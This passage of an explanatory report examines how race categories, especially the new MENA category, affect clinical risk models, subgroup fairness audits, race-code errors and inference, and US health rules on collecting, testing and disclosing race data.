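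With the new codes, the calculator was no better at distinguishing higher-risk from lower-risk patients. Its predicted risks did match the actual rates more closely, but the researchers had readjusted the whole formula to these same patients, which would have improved the match even with the old codes. The overall result is also weak evidence about small groups, because 80% of the patients were White and only 58 had been coded as "Asian/Other", the category that the new codes mainly split up.

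A hospital could test its own model more directly. *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease* describes changing each test patient's race code, keeping everything else the same, and applying the original cutoff. Doing this for patients with a detailed code for Lebanese would show how many cross the cutoff because of the new code. It would not show which of the two estimates is better, since that depends on who later becomes ill.

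### What happens when developers add or remove race

Experiments on race as an input have produced mixed results. Many report the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, predicted whether cancer would return after surgery in 4,230 patients of a California health system. They compared a model without race with three that used it. The simplest of the three added race and let its effect vary with the stage of the cancer. The table shows what happens if doctors follow up everyone with an estimated risk of at least 5 percent:

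| Group | Cancer returned within 3 years | Recurrences missed, without race | Recurrences missed, with race | False alarms, without race | False alarms, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9.5% | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 13.8% | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 13.0% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 12.5% | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

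Adding race did not make the model more accurate overall. The AUC stayed at 0.75, and the share of missed recurrences was 7.2 percent without race and 7.3 percent with it. Race mainly changed whose recurrences the model missed. At these rates, the model with race would miss about ten more recurrences among White patients and about ten fewer among everyone else, while more minority patients would have unnecessary tests. Khor and colleagues consider a missed recurrence far worse than an unnecessary test, and by that standard the model with race treats the groups more evenly. But ten patients is a small number, and the margins of error are wide.

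Of the other two models, one let race change the effect of every variable, and the other used a separate formula for each group. Both had a lower AUC, 0.73, probably because the groups, the smallest of which had 490 patients, were too small to estimate so many effects. Most health systems will have fewer MENA patients than that for years, so a separate MENA formula would probably do even worse.

Race can also help a model when another field is less reliable for some groups. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied 77,836 adults in the South, 69 percent of them Black, and predicted who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. A family history of the disease normally raises the risk. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history (5.9 versus 8.4 percent)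 and more likely not to know whether they had one, although their cancer rate was slightly higher. Many of those recorded as having no family history may have one they never learned of.

In the model without race, family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.26 for everyone. In the model with race, it multiplied them by 1.80 for White participants. For Black participants, a correction factor of 0.56 reduced this to about 1.02, or almost no effect. Adding race also raised the estimates for Black participants with no reported family history.

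Adding race barely improved the AUC for Black participants, which rose from 0.608 to 0.611, but it made a large difference to who might be offered screening, raising Black participants' share of the higher-risk half from 66 to 74 percent. The pattern held when Zink and colleagues checked several other explanations, such as income and insurance. The same problem could affect MENA immigrants whose relatives' medical records are abroad, but a model can only correct for it if the data identify these patients.

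In the Boston emergency model, adding race changed the estimates without making them more accurate. Accuracy was 76.8 percent with and without race, and the model with race identified slightly fewer of the admitted patients (59.2 versus 61.3 percent). Licoppe and colleagues describe some of the changes as large, based on the average change divided by a standard deviation. But White patients' estimates rose by only 1.9 percentage points on average, so a change that is large by this measure can still be small for a typical patient.

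### The case for and against using race

Supporters of including race mainly argue that leaving it out can harm the patients the omission is supposed to protect. If Black patients' cancer returns more often for reasons their medical records don't capture, a model without race will tend to underestimate their risk, and they may get too little follow-up. This argument doesn't depend on race being biological. Khor and colleagues attribute the differences to systemic racism and call the use of race a practical but short-term solution.

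Opponents reply that race is a crude substitute for whatever causes the difference, and that using it can make a social category look like a biological one. They can point to several models that work as well without race. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes a calculator that estimated a woman's chance of a vaginal birth after a cesarean and gave Black and Hispanic women a 15 to 18 percent lower chance than White women. A 2021 version replaced race with clinical facts such as chronic high blood pressure and performed equally well. The American Heart Association's PREVENT model for heart disease also dropped race without losing accuracy.

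Shah and colleagues' lung study offers evidence both for and against replacing race with other variables. In the American data, adding race to the height-based model reduced the error for Black participants by 29.5 percent. Once the model also included sitting height and waist size, adding race reduced the error by only 0.9 percent, so race had mostly been a proxy for body proportions. But in the British data, adding race still reduced the error by 40 percent after the same measurements were included. Adding immigration status, another possible replacement, reduced the error for Black and Asian people in Britain but raised it for Hispanic Americans from 0.38 to 0.55 liters.

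Whether using race as an input helps patients depends largely on what the model predicts. Cancer recurrence is a medical event, so a more accurate estimate can help the patient. But hospital admission is a doctor's decision, and if doctors admitted Hispanic patients too rarely in the past, a model that uses race can predict those decisions more accurately and so repeat the mistake.

People also disagree about what is fair, and a model's accuracy can't settle that. Some think two patients with the same clinical facts should get the same care whatever their race. Others think a group with worse outcomes should get more care until its outcomes catch up. Khor and colleagues point out that a model can sometimes satisfy both views, but only if the developer finds other variables that can replace race as a predictor.

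Tsalidis and colleagues take no side on whether models should use race as an input. They refer researchers to the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, for guidance on weighing the competing factors. Judging by their account, the Academies leave the decision to be made case by case. *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health* (2025), guidance from a program funded by the National Institutes of Health, also urges caution without ruling race out.

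Tsalidis and colleagues also want AI developers to follow a National Academies report on genomics. Under its guidance, researchers should disclose how they chose and assigned group labels, avoid assuming that groups are uniform or stable over time, and apply labels "consistently to all participants." A training file that lists one Lebanese patient as White in 2024 and another as MENA in 2027 breaks the consistency rule, even if both hospitals followed the standard they were using.

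### Whether deleting the field solves the problem

The simplest response to these problems is to delete the race field, and this does solve the re-coding problem. A model with no race column gives the Lebanese patient the same estimate before and after the hospital changes its form. A developer whose model gains little from race, as in the Boston case, therefore has a good reason to leave it out.

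Removing race from a model's inputs doesn't make its estimates right, however. The model still learns from data that counts most MENA patients as part of a much larger group. If MENA patients have a higher risk for reasons the other inputs don't capture, the model will underestimate it. The developer also still needs race data to check whether the model's errors differ between groups.

*Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, such as heart rate and blood pressure. A model without a race column could therefore still treat groups differently, and nobody could tell from its list of inputs.

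### Recovering race from medical images

The best-known evidence that race is hard to remove from a model's inputs comes from X-rays. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from the image alone, a task radiologists generally believe they can't do. On chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99. Models also predicted race well from CT scans and mammograms.

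Gichoya and colleagues then looked for the source of the signal. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses predicted it with an AUC of at most 0.61. Combining age, sex, disease and body size gave 0.65. The models could still predict race when the researchers removed the brightest parts of the image, such as bone, or kept only a ninth of it. They could even do so from images so heavily filtered that radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays. The researchers never identified what the models were using and concluded that removing it might be impossible.

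Later studies suggest that models that predict race from medical images may rely on other traits that correlate with race in the training data. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, used heart ultrasound videos from two California health systems. Their models predicted sex well at the second system, with an AUC of 0.85, but race only modestly, at 0.63 to 0.71. They then varied the share of men among White and non-White patients in the training data. With equal shares, the model could hardly predict race. When nearly all the White patients were men and nearly all the non-White patients were women, it performed almost as well as a model that predicts sex, apparently because it had learned to recognize sex and used that to guess race.

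Ordinary data contain many weaker patterns of this kind. *RadDiff* (2026), a system that describes in words how two sets of images differ, compared chest X-rays that a model had confidently classified as White or Asian. For example, the White set had more implanted drug-delivery ports and more large hernias. The study concludes that non-biological factors largely explain the predictions. That may be right, but a difference between the two sets doesn't prove the model relied on it.

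A model that can learn race doesn't necessarily use it for diagnosis. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained a model to detect disease on chest X-rays, froze it, and tested how well its internal representations predicted race. The AUC was 0.64, far below what Gichoya and colleagues achieved with models trained to predict race, though the two studies used different patient groups and methods. Sutariya and Petersen also summarize earlier work by Glocker and colleagues, who found about as much racial information in disease models as in a model trained on everyday photographs. This suggests that the disease models made little or no use of race.

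Simple changes to X-rays can make race harder to predict from them. When Sutariya and Petersen cropped the images to the lungs, the AUC for race fell from 0.62 to 0.59 at an outside hospital, while the AUC for disease stayed almost the same. Cropping did not affect race prediction at the original hospital.

None of these experiments shows whether a model can recognize MENA patients. Gichoya and colleagues tested only Asian, Black and White patients, and left out Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded them inconsistently. Most MENA patients were presumably in the White group. If a hospital recorded a Lebanese patient as White, a model that classifies the patient's X-ray as White is scored as correct. A high AUC for White therefore doesn't show whether a model could distinguish MENA patients from other White patients. Testing this would require images from patients who had reported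 their own identity on a form with a MENA box.

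## Testing a model across groups when the groups change

A subgroup audit compares how well a model works for different groups of patients. The results depend on both the model and who is in each group, so they can change when a hospital switches to the 2024 categories, even if the model stays the same. The new categories can also reveal errors that were hidden under the old ones, but only if the hospital has enough patients in the new groups to measure those errors.

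### What an audit measures

Most audits start from a cutoff. The model flags every patient whose estimated risk is above it, and the auditor later checks who had the outcome, such as a return to the hospital. Patients who had it are positive cases, and the rest are negative cases. For each group, the auditor can then calculate:

- Sensitivity = flagged positive cases ÷ all positive cases
- False-positive rate = flagged negative cases ÷ all negative cases
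- Calibration error = average estimated risk − share of patients who had the outcome

A model with low sensitivity misses many patients who needed help, and one with a high false-positive rate flags many people for follow-up they didn't need. Calibration compares the model's risk estimates with actual outcomes and needs no cutoff. If a model gives 1,000 patients an average risk of 12 percent and 150 of them return, its estimates for that group are too low by an average of 3 percentage points.

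The measures can conflict. Suppose a disease is more common in one group, and the model's estimates are right for everyone. A larger share of that group will be above the cutoff, so the group will usually have both a higher sensitivity and a higher false-positive rate. An auditor who wants equal error rates would have to set different cutoffs for the groups or make the estimates worse. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends choosing the criterion according to how doctors will use the model. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* found 63 fairness measures in 42 studies. Only 19 of the measures were developed specifically for health care.

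### How a large group hides a small one

A group's sensitivity is a weighted average of the sensitivities of the people placed in it, with each subgroup's share of the positive cases as its weight. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 90 percent for White patients and 75 percent for MENA patients, who make up 3 percent of the positive cases in the old White category. An audit under the 1997 standard would give the White group a sensitivity of

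0.97 × 90% + 0.03 × 75% = 89.55%.

The model misses one in ten White patients and one in four MENA patients, but the auditor sees a combined sensitivity that rounds to 90 percent. Even if the model missed every MENA patient, the combined sensitivity would still be 87.3 percent.

Once the hospital separates the two groups, the White figure rises from 89.55 to 90 percent, even though the model has not changed. Similarly, the White disease rate in the earlier example fell with no change in patients' health.

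False-positive rates average in the same way, except that the weights are shares of the negative cases. Calibration errors can cancel out completely across subgroups. In the health system described earlier, a disease affected 16 percent of MENA patients and 10.12 percent of the old White group as a whole. A model that gave everyone in that group a risk of 10.12 percent would have no calibration error for the group, but its estimate for MENA patients would be almost 6 percentage points too low.

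The AUC doesn't average like this, because it also depends on comparisons between patients in different subgroups. An auditor therefore can't work out the AUC of the old White group from the separate AUCs for White and MENA patients.

### Detailed groups in a Boston emergency department

The best evidence that broad categories hide such differences comes from *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023). The study analyzed about 418,000 visits by 201,000 adults to the emergency department of one Boston hospital. The hospital's race field has broad categories and more specific ones, such as "Asian - Chinese", which let the researchers divide White, Black, Hispanic and Asian patients into 26 detailed groups.

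The study tested predictions of three outcomes. About 45 percent of visits led to a hospital stay, 6 percent led to death in the hospital or a transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, and 3 percent of patients came back within 72 hours of leaving. Movva and colleagues trained a regression model for each outcome on 64 facts about the patient, including age, vital signs and past illnesses, but not race. They also tested two existing scores that doctors can calculate from age and vital signs.

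The researchers trained and tested the models 1,000 times, each time on a different random split of the patients, to see how much the results varied by chance. They then compared each detailed group with the broad group it belonged to. With 26 groups, three outcomes and four measures, that made 312 comparisons, and about 16 of them would look significant at the usual 5 percent level by luck alone. To correct for this, they multiplied every p-value by 312.

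Many differences remained. The table covers the three trained models and counts, for each measure, the combinations of outcome and broad group in which at least one detailed group differed significantly from its broad group:

| Measure | Combinations with a significant difference, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 12 |
| False-negative rate (positive cases missed) | 8 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 8 |
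| AUC | 6 |

Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. The precision-recall curve shows how precision changes as the cutoff falls and the model flags more of the patients who have the outcome.

Movva and colleagues also compared the size of the hidden differences with that of the differences audits usually report. They calculated how much each measure varied across the four broad groups and how much it varied, on average, across the detailed groups inside them. The variation inside the broad groups was larger for 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure, sometimes more than twice as large. Small groups produce erratic figures, which could have created this result, so the researchers shrank the broad groups to about the size of the detailed ones and repeated the comparison. The variation inside the broad groups was still larger for the same 9 combinations.

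#### Why the groups differed

Predictions for Brazilian patients, whom the study counts as White, scored worse on the precision-recall measure than predictions for White patients as a whole for all three outcomes. When predicting hospital stays, the model also produced more false negatives and fewer false positives for Brazilian patients. Movva and colleagues say this is because Brazilians are hospitalized less often, so the model underestimates their risk.

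The first half of that explanation is probably enough. In a group with generally lower risks, fewer patients are above a fixed cutoff, so even a model with correct estimates will tend to miss more positive cases and raise fewer false alarms. The precision-recall measure also tends to be lower when the outcome is rarer. Some of the differences in the first three rows of the table may therefore reflect how common the outcome was rather than how good the estimates were. They would still be harmful, because the hospital would overlook more of the Brazilian patients who needed a bed.

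The AUC doesn't depend on the outcome rate in this way, and it still differed in half of the combinations. Calibration also differed. To measure calibration error, the researchers sorted patients into ten equal bands by estimated risk and averaged the absolute differences between the average estimate and the actual rate in each band. For the whole sample, the error was 2.5 percentage points for hospital stays and less than 0.3 points for the other outcomes. But in 8 of the 12 combinations of outcome and broad group, at least one detailed group's error was significantly different from that of its broad group.

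The number of patients in each group mostly didn't explain how well the models worked for that group. But the groups differed in their illnesses. For example, hypothyroidism was almost three times as common among Indian patients as among other Asian patients. Nurses also give each arriving patient an urgency score from 1 to 5, and in three of the four broad groups, the link between that score and death or intensive care varied by detailed group. The nurses may therefore judge urgency more accurately for some groups than for others.

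#### What the study leaves out

The results come from one department in one city, and Movva and colleagues caution against applying their findings about any particular group elsewhere. They treat race as self-reported, but the hospital collects it mainly at registration, where clerks in some hospitals guess. Classifying Brazilians as White is also disputed, although reclassifying them would only move them from one broad group's average to another's.

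The study has a larger gap for MENA patients, because none of its detailed White groups (Russian, Brazilian, Portuguese, Eastern European and other European) is MENA. About 92 percent of the visits by White patients have no detailed group recorded, and a Lebanese patient's visits would most likely be among them. The study is good evidence that broad categories hide differences, but it can't show whether the models work worse for MENA patients.

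### Later audits and the missing MENA results

Audits since then have mostly kept the broad categories. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to find enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images. The table gives its sensitivity by race, with 95 percent margins of error:

| Group | Images | Sensitivity |
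|---|---|---|
| White | 12,635 | 43% ± 2 |
| Asian | 2,418 | 48% ± 5 |
| Black | 1,164 | 60% ± 6 |

The model detected a larger share of enlarged hearts in Black patients than in White patients, but it also raised more false alarms. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* summarizes earlier work in which chest X-ray models more often failed to detect disease in Black and Hispanic patients. The findings don't contradict each other, because the tasks differ, but a hospital can't assume that a gap in one model will appear in another.

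Bissoto and colleagues also used an algorithm to sort the images into 15 groups without using race. Sensitivity ranged from 10 to 98 percent across these groups, compared with 39 to 60 percent across groups defined by race, age, sex, other diseases or the way staff took the X-ray. The range is wide partly because the algorithm used the model's own predictions to form the groups. One group consists largely of images the model called positive, so it was bound to have high sensitivity and many false alarms. The AUC also varied more across the 15 groups, from 0.67 to 0.89, which suggests that some of the differences are real. The images in a group rarely had race in common. The direction of the X-ray beam and the presence of tubes or pacemakers mattered more.

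A model can fail an audit for a mixed category without anyone knowing which patients are affected. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* describes a study in which Lucas and colleagues used data from 112,077 patients to test four models that predict readmission after colorectal cancer surgery. They applied the four-fifths rule from employment law, under which the rate of favorable predictions in one group should be between 0.80 and 1.25 times the rate in another. The models passed for Black patients compared with White patients and failed only for "Other", a group that made up less than 6 percent of the patients and may have included some the hospitals had misclassified.

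The rule compares predictions, not errors, so the failure could reflect a real difference in readmissions. Nobody can properly investigate whether it does without knowing who the "Other" patients are. A hospital that adds MENA to its form but not to its model's list of categories will put more patients in "Other".

Audits of American clinical models that report Middle Eastern and North African (MENA) patients separately are hard to find. *Survival prediction in triple-negative breast cancer* checks a model for fairness in MENA patients, but it compares them only with one another, for example by age or type of surgery. It can't show whether an American hospital's model works as well for Lebanese American women as for White women. Most hospital files don't identify MENA patients, and developers often report little about race. According to a review that Bissoto and colleagues cite, fewer than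 4 percent of AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration come with any information on race or ethnicity.

### When some of the race codes are wrong

A MENA code makes a separate figure possible, but wrong codes distort it. In the earlier example, suppose a fifth of the positive cases recorded as MENA are in fact White. The MENA group's sensitivity is then

0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 90% = 78%.

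The model appears to work better for MENA patients than it actually does. If 45 percent of the group were really White, as in the earlier example where clerks guessed, the figure would be about 82 percent.

When the coding mistakes have nothing to do with whether the model catches the patient, they always shrink the gap:

measured gap = true gap × (share of the MENA group coded correctly + share of the White group coded correctly − 1).

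An auditor who knows these shares can reverse the calculation. For example, a hospital could ask a random sample of patients how they identify and find that 80 percent of its MENA codes are right. The auditor would then solve 78 = 0.8x + 0.2 × 90 to get the true figure, 75 percent.

The correction fails if the mistakes are related to how well the model works, and then the gap can be wrong in either direction. Suppose there are 10,000 positive cases in the old White group, 300 of them MENA, and the model catches 225 of the 300. A hospital relies on addresses and identifies only the 100 MENA cases in one heavily Lebanese neighborhood. The other 200 stay in the White group:

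| Situation | Measured MENA sensitivity | Measured White sensitivity | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All codes correct | 75% | 90.0% | 15 points |
| 60 MENA and 60 White cases swapped at random | 78% | 89.9% | 12 points |
| Only the neighborhood identified, and its clinic keeps poor records | 60% | 89.8% | 30 points |
| Only the neighborhood identified, and its clinic keeps good records | 95% | 89.5% | 6 points in favor of MENA patients |

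The true gap is 15 points in every row. In the third row, the model catches 60 of the 100 neighborhood cases because the clinic leaves out facts the model needs. In the last row, it catches 95 of them, and the 70 MENA patients it misses elsewhere count as White.

### When the file has no race at all

BISG uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial or ethnic group. Analysts can then assign the person to a group if its probability passes a threshold, or count them partly in every group in proportion to the probabilities.

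Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, compared the two approaches on mortgage applications, using location to estimate race. Labels generally exaggerated the gap between groups, by an amount that depended heavily on the threshold. Counting people in proportion tended to understate the gap, because it treats everyone with the same surname and address as equally likely to have been approved, whatever their race. If lenders reject Black applicants more often than their White neighbors, the method attributes some of those extra rejections to the White group.

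Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, consider an analyst with two files. Both contain surnames and addresses, but the model's results are only in one and race is only in the other. They proved that even with unlimited data, the two files are normally compatible with many different gaps between racial groups. Any single figure for the gap, whatever method produced it, therefore depends on an assumption that the data can't confirm.

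The analyst can still calculate the smallest and largest possible gap. Among patients with the same surname and address, the number of MENA cases that the model flagged must lie between two limits:

max(0, flagged + MENA − total) ≤ flagged MENA ≤ min(flagged, MENA).

In the earlier example, the model flagged 8,955 of the 10,000 positive cases and missed 1,045. If an analyst knows only that 300 of the positive cases are MENA, this formula doesn't narrow the model's possible sensitivity for that group. The missed cases could include all 300 or none of them, so the sensitivity could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

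Now suppose that surnames and birthplaces pick out 300 cases of which 270 are MENA, and that the model flagged 230 of these 300. At least 200 and at most 230 of the flagged cases must be MENA. The remaining 30 MENA cases are somewhere among the other 9,700, and the model may have flagged any number of them. It therefore flagged between 200 and 260 MENA cases in all, which gives these results:

| Method | MENA sensitivity | White sensitivity | Gap |
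|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 75% | 90.0% | 15 points |
| Label all 300 as MENA | 77% | 89.9% | 13 points |
| Count people in proportion | 78% | 89.9% | 12 points |
| Bounds | 67% to 87% | 89.6% to 90.3% | 3 to 24 points |

The bounds are wide, but they prove that the model works worse for MENA patients in this sample. The analyst cannot know that the two single figures are closer to the truth.

Bounds get narrower when the substitutes for race predict race or the model's results well. Kallus and colleagues show this with two cases where they knew people's race and could check the answer. The first used 14,903 mortgage applications, with county and income as substitutes for race. The range of possible gaps in approval was wide for every group and included zero, so county and income weren't enough to establish whether there was a gap. The file had no surnames, so this was not a full test of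 BISG.

The second case was a formula for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner, in 4,891 patients. The researchers measured how often the formula recommended a high dose to patients who needed one. Two genes predict both race and the right dose fairly well. Using these genes as substitutes for race, the researchers calculated bounds that proved the formula did worse for Asian patients than for the rest. Adding data on the patients' other medicines also showed that it did better for Black patients than for the rest. The comparison between White and Black patients remained unclear.

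For MENA patients, surnames and addresses will usually be much weaker clues than those genes were. A hospital would probably get a more useful answer by asking a random sample of patients about their background than by refining its estimates.

### Whether finer groups are worth the noise

The main objection to splitting patients into smaller groups is that the results become too erratic to use. The number of positive cases needed to measure a sensitivity p to within a margin m, with 95 percent confidence, is approximately

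n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m².

For a sensitivity of 75 percent and a margin of 5 points, this gives about 290 positive MENA cases. Since MENA patients are 3 percent of the positive cases in the old White group, the hospital would need about 9,600 positive cases in that group. If one patient in ten has the outcome, that means 96,000 patients recorded as White. Few hospitals will have that many for years, particularly since hospitals will be slow to add the MENA code to existing patients' records.

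A hospital needs far fewer cases to detect a 15-point gap than to measure it precisely. With about 50 positive MENA cases, it would have a better than 80 percent chance of finding that the model's sensitivity for MENA patients is below 90 percent. Getting that many would still take about 1,700 positive cases in the old White group.

Model performance is even harder to measure for detailed categories. Movva and colleagues' data include 779 visits by Cuban patients. If 3 percent of those visits led to a return within 72 hours, there would be about 23 positive cases, and a sensitivity of 75 percent would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

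Testing many small groups also produces false alarms. Suppose an auditor tests 20 groups with 30 positive cases each, and the model's true sensitivity is 90 percent in every group. Each group has a 7 percent chance of showing a measured sensitivity of 80 percent or less by luck. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 78 percent, so the auditor will probably report a gap of 10 points or more that doesn't exist.

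A correction like the one Movva and colleagues used prevents most false alarms, but it also makes real gaps harder to detect. With 290 positive MENA cases, correcting for 312 comparisons widens the margin of error from 5 points to almost 10. An auditor can limit this widening by choosing a few groups and measures before looking at the results, as *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends.

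#### Combining hospitals

Ten hospitals with 30 positive MENA cases each can reach the 5-point margin by pooling their 300 cases. But the hospitals have to use the same criteria to record patients as MENA, and Tsalidis and colleagues warn that inconsistent race data may obstruct efforts to monitor AI models for bias.

Merging the data can also hide a gap that exists in every hospital. Suppose there are two:

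| Hospital | White sensitivity | MENA sensitivity | Share of White cases | Share of MENA cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 85% | 25% | 75% |
| B | 75% | 65% | 75% | 25% |
| Both together | 80% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

The model works 10 points worse for MENA patients in both hospitals, but most of them go to the hospital where it works better for everyone, so the combined figures are equal. Something similar seems to have happened in a real audit. *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?* (2025) tested a model that outlines breast tumors on scans from several centers and found an ethnic gap "entirely masked by pooling data". Auditors can avoid this by comparing the groups within each hospital and then averaging the differences.

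#### Borrowing information from other groups

A multilevel model estimates all the groups at once and pulls each group's figure toward a common average. The pull is stronger for smaller groups. Suppose a model flags 18 of 30 positive MENA cases, or 60 percent, while the average for all groups is 90 percent. If groups typically differ from the average by about 9 points, the multilevel estimate would be about 75 percent. If the model instead flagged 180 of 300 cases, the estimate would be about 63 percent.

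This makes extreme results from tiny groups much less likely to cause a false alarm, but it can also conceal a real failure. If the model's true sensitivity for MENA patients is 60 percent, the smaller hospital's estimate of 75 percent is too high because it mixes in people for whom the model works better, much as the old categories did. The choice of average also matters. Pulling the estimate for Lebanese patients toward the average for other MENA patients assumes that the two groups are alike, and in Boston, detailed groups within a broad category often differed from one another as much as the broad categories did. An auditor who uses a multilevel model should therefore publish the raw counts too.

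#### Reporting the uncertainty

The simplest answer to the objection is to publish an uncertainty range with every figure. The review of 63 fairness measures lists handling uncertainty as one of the field's gaps.

Suppose a clinic's model flags 24 of the 30 MENA patients who have a condition. Its true sensitivity for MENA patients could plausibly be anywhere from 63 to 90 percent. If its sensitivity for White patients is 90 percent, a report could correctly call the difference "not statistically significant", but many readers would take that to mean the model works equally well for both groups. The data are also compatible with a gap of 27 percentage points.

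The objection is a good reason not to withdraw or retrain a model because of one small group's result. It is a weak reason not to record the group, since an analyst can merge small categories later but can't split a broad one. A false alarm also does less harm than an overlooked gap. After a false alarm, a hospital spends time checking more patients' records, but if it overlooks a real gap, the model keeps missing one MENA patient in four.

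## What rules ask of developers and what would make the data more reliable

No federal rule plainly requires a hospital to audit its models by race. The law can separately require collecting patients' race, checking whether a model treats groups unequally, and disclosing what data a model learned from. A hospital that records race carefully may still never test a model, and a developer may fully describe a dataset in which half the race codes are guesses.

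| Rule | Who it applies to | Duty | Uses OMB's categories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3101 of the Public Health Service Act | Federally run or funded health programs | Collect race data | Yes, through HHS standards |
| Section 1557 rule on decision-support tools | Hospitals, insurers and others with federal health funding | Reduce the risk of discrimination | No |
| Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Anyone with federal funding | Avoid intentional discrimination | No |
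| HTI-1 rule on certified software | Makers of health-record software | Disclose facts about predictive tools | Yes, the 1997 ones |
| Food and Drug Administration guidance | Makers of drugs and devices | None, only recommendations | Yes, for clinical trials |
| Article 10 of the EU AI Act | Developers of high-risk AI for the EU market | Check training data for gaps and bias | No |

### The duty to collect

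According to Tsalidis and colleagues, Section 3101 requires health programs and surveys that the federal government runs or supports to collect race data under HHS standards. Those standards subdivide some of the 1997 categories but leave White as a single group, so a Lebanese patient is still recorded only as White. The statute also weakens the requirement by forbidding data collection under it unless Congress has set aside money for that purpose.

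HHS considered a broader duty to collect data when it wrote its 2024 rule on discrimination in health care. Some commenters wanted hospitals and insurers to collect detailed, self-reported data, while others asked HHS not to add to their workload. HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024) left the duty out and promised more research. HHS noted that its civil rights office can already demand data to check compliance with the law, but the office can't obtain data that a hospital never collected.

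### The duty to test

The same rule implements Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. One provision covers "patient care decision support tools". According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, these include software as well as paper tools such as triage flowcharts, but only if they support clinical decisions.

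The provision prohibits hospitals and other covered organizations from discriminating through these tools. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. These duties fall on the organizations using the tools, so a company that only builds models will mostly encounter them through customers' questions.

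Because the provision covers national origin, it protects the Lebanese patient even if her record lists her as White. But someone would still have to show that a model treats patients like her worse, and they can't do that with a file that codes them all as White.

The provision also doesn't specify how a hospital should look for discrimination. Most clinical models use age or sex, so a hospital that searches properly will identify nearly all of its models. It could then check a model for unfairness to older patients without ever comparing the model's errors by race. If the model has no race field, nothing in the provision specifically prompts that comparison.

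The American College of Radiology gave May 1, 2025 as the deadline for complying. It also pointed to changed policy priorities, a reorganization at HHS and the removal of several online compliance resources, which make enforcement hard to predict. In October 2025, a federal court struck down only the parts of the rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The HHS notice in the Federal Register (2026) doesn't list the provision on decision-support tools among the affected parts and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force.

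#### The end of disparate impact under Title VI

Title VI prohibits discrimination based on race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. Until July 2026, HHS's regulations under Title VI also covered disparate impact, where a practice harms one group more than others without a good enough reason, even if no one intended the harm. HHS then removed those provisions with immediate effect.

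Suppose a clinic uses software that double-books patients who seem likely to miss appointments. The software doesn't use race, but it double-books Black patients twice as often as White patients. Under the old regulations, HHS could act on that result if the clinic couldn't justify it. Now HHS needs evidence that the clinic meant to disadvantage Black patients. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as part of that evidence, so the clinic's race data remain relevant.

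LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, a summary by an association of care providers for older people, notes that HHS issued the change without asking for public comment. Patients have been unable to sue over disparate impact under Title VI since 2001, when the Supreme Court ruled that they could sue only over intentional discrimination. That left enforcement by HHS as the main way to address disparate impact under Title VI. HHS also deleted a passage that let organizations give special consideration to race to reach groups they weren't serving adequately. A hospital planning outreach to MENA patients therefore no longer has that explicit permission, though the deletion does not ban such outreach.

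HHS argues that the old provisions went beyond the statute and pushed organizations to balance their numbers by race to lower their legal risk. Its announcement gives no example of a hospital that did so. NHeLP, a health law advocacy group, objected to a similar change at the Justice Department, arguing that it will make discriminatory effects in health care harder to identify and remedy.

HHS has a point about incentives, since the easiest way to satisfy a rule about unequal numbers is to adjust the numbers. But a test of intent works poorly for clinical models, because they can fail a group of patients without anyone intending it. In the earlier example, the model missed 40 percent of the MENA cases at a neighborhood clinic because the clinic's records were missing information.

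It is unclear whether unequal results alone can still violate Section 1557. LeadingAge describes the July change as limited to Title VI, and CHLPI (2025), a health law center at Harvard, reports that plaintiffs have brought disparate-impact claims under Section 1557 itself. However, under the Section 1557 rule, organizations must follow the specific prohibitions in the Title VI regulations, and that list is now shorter. The rule also provides that those prohibitions don't limit its general ban on discrimination. Both sides can cite the rule, so the courts will probably have to decide.

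### The duty to disclose

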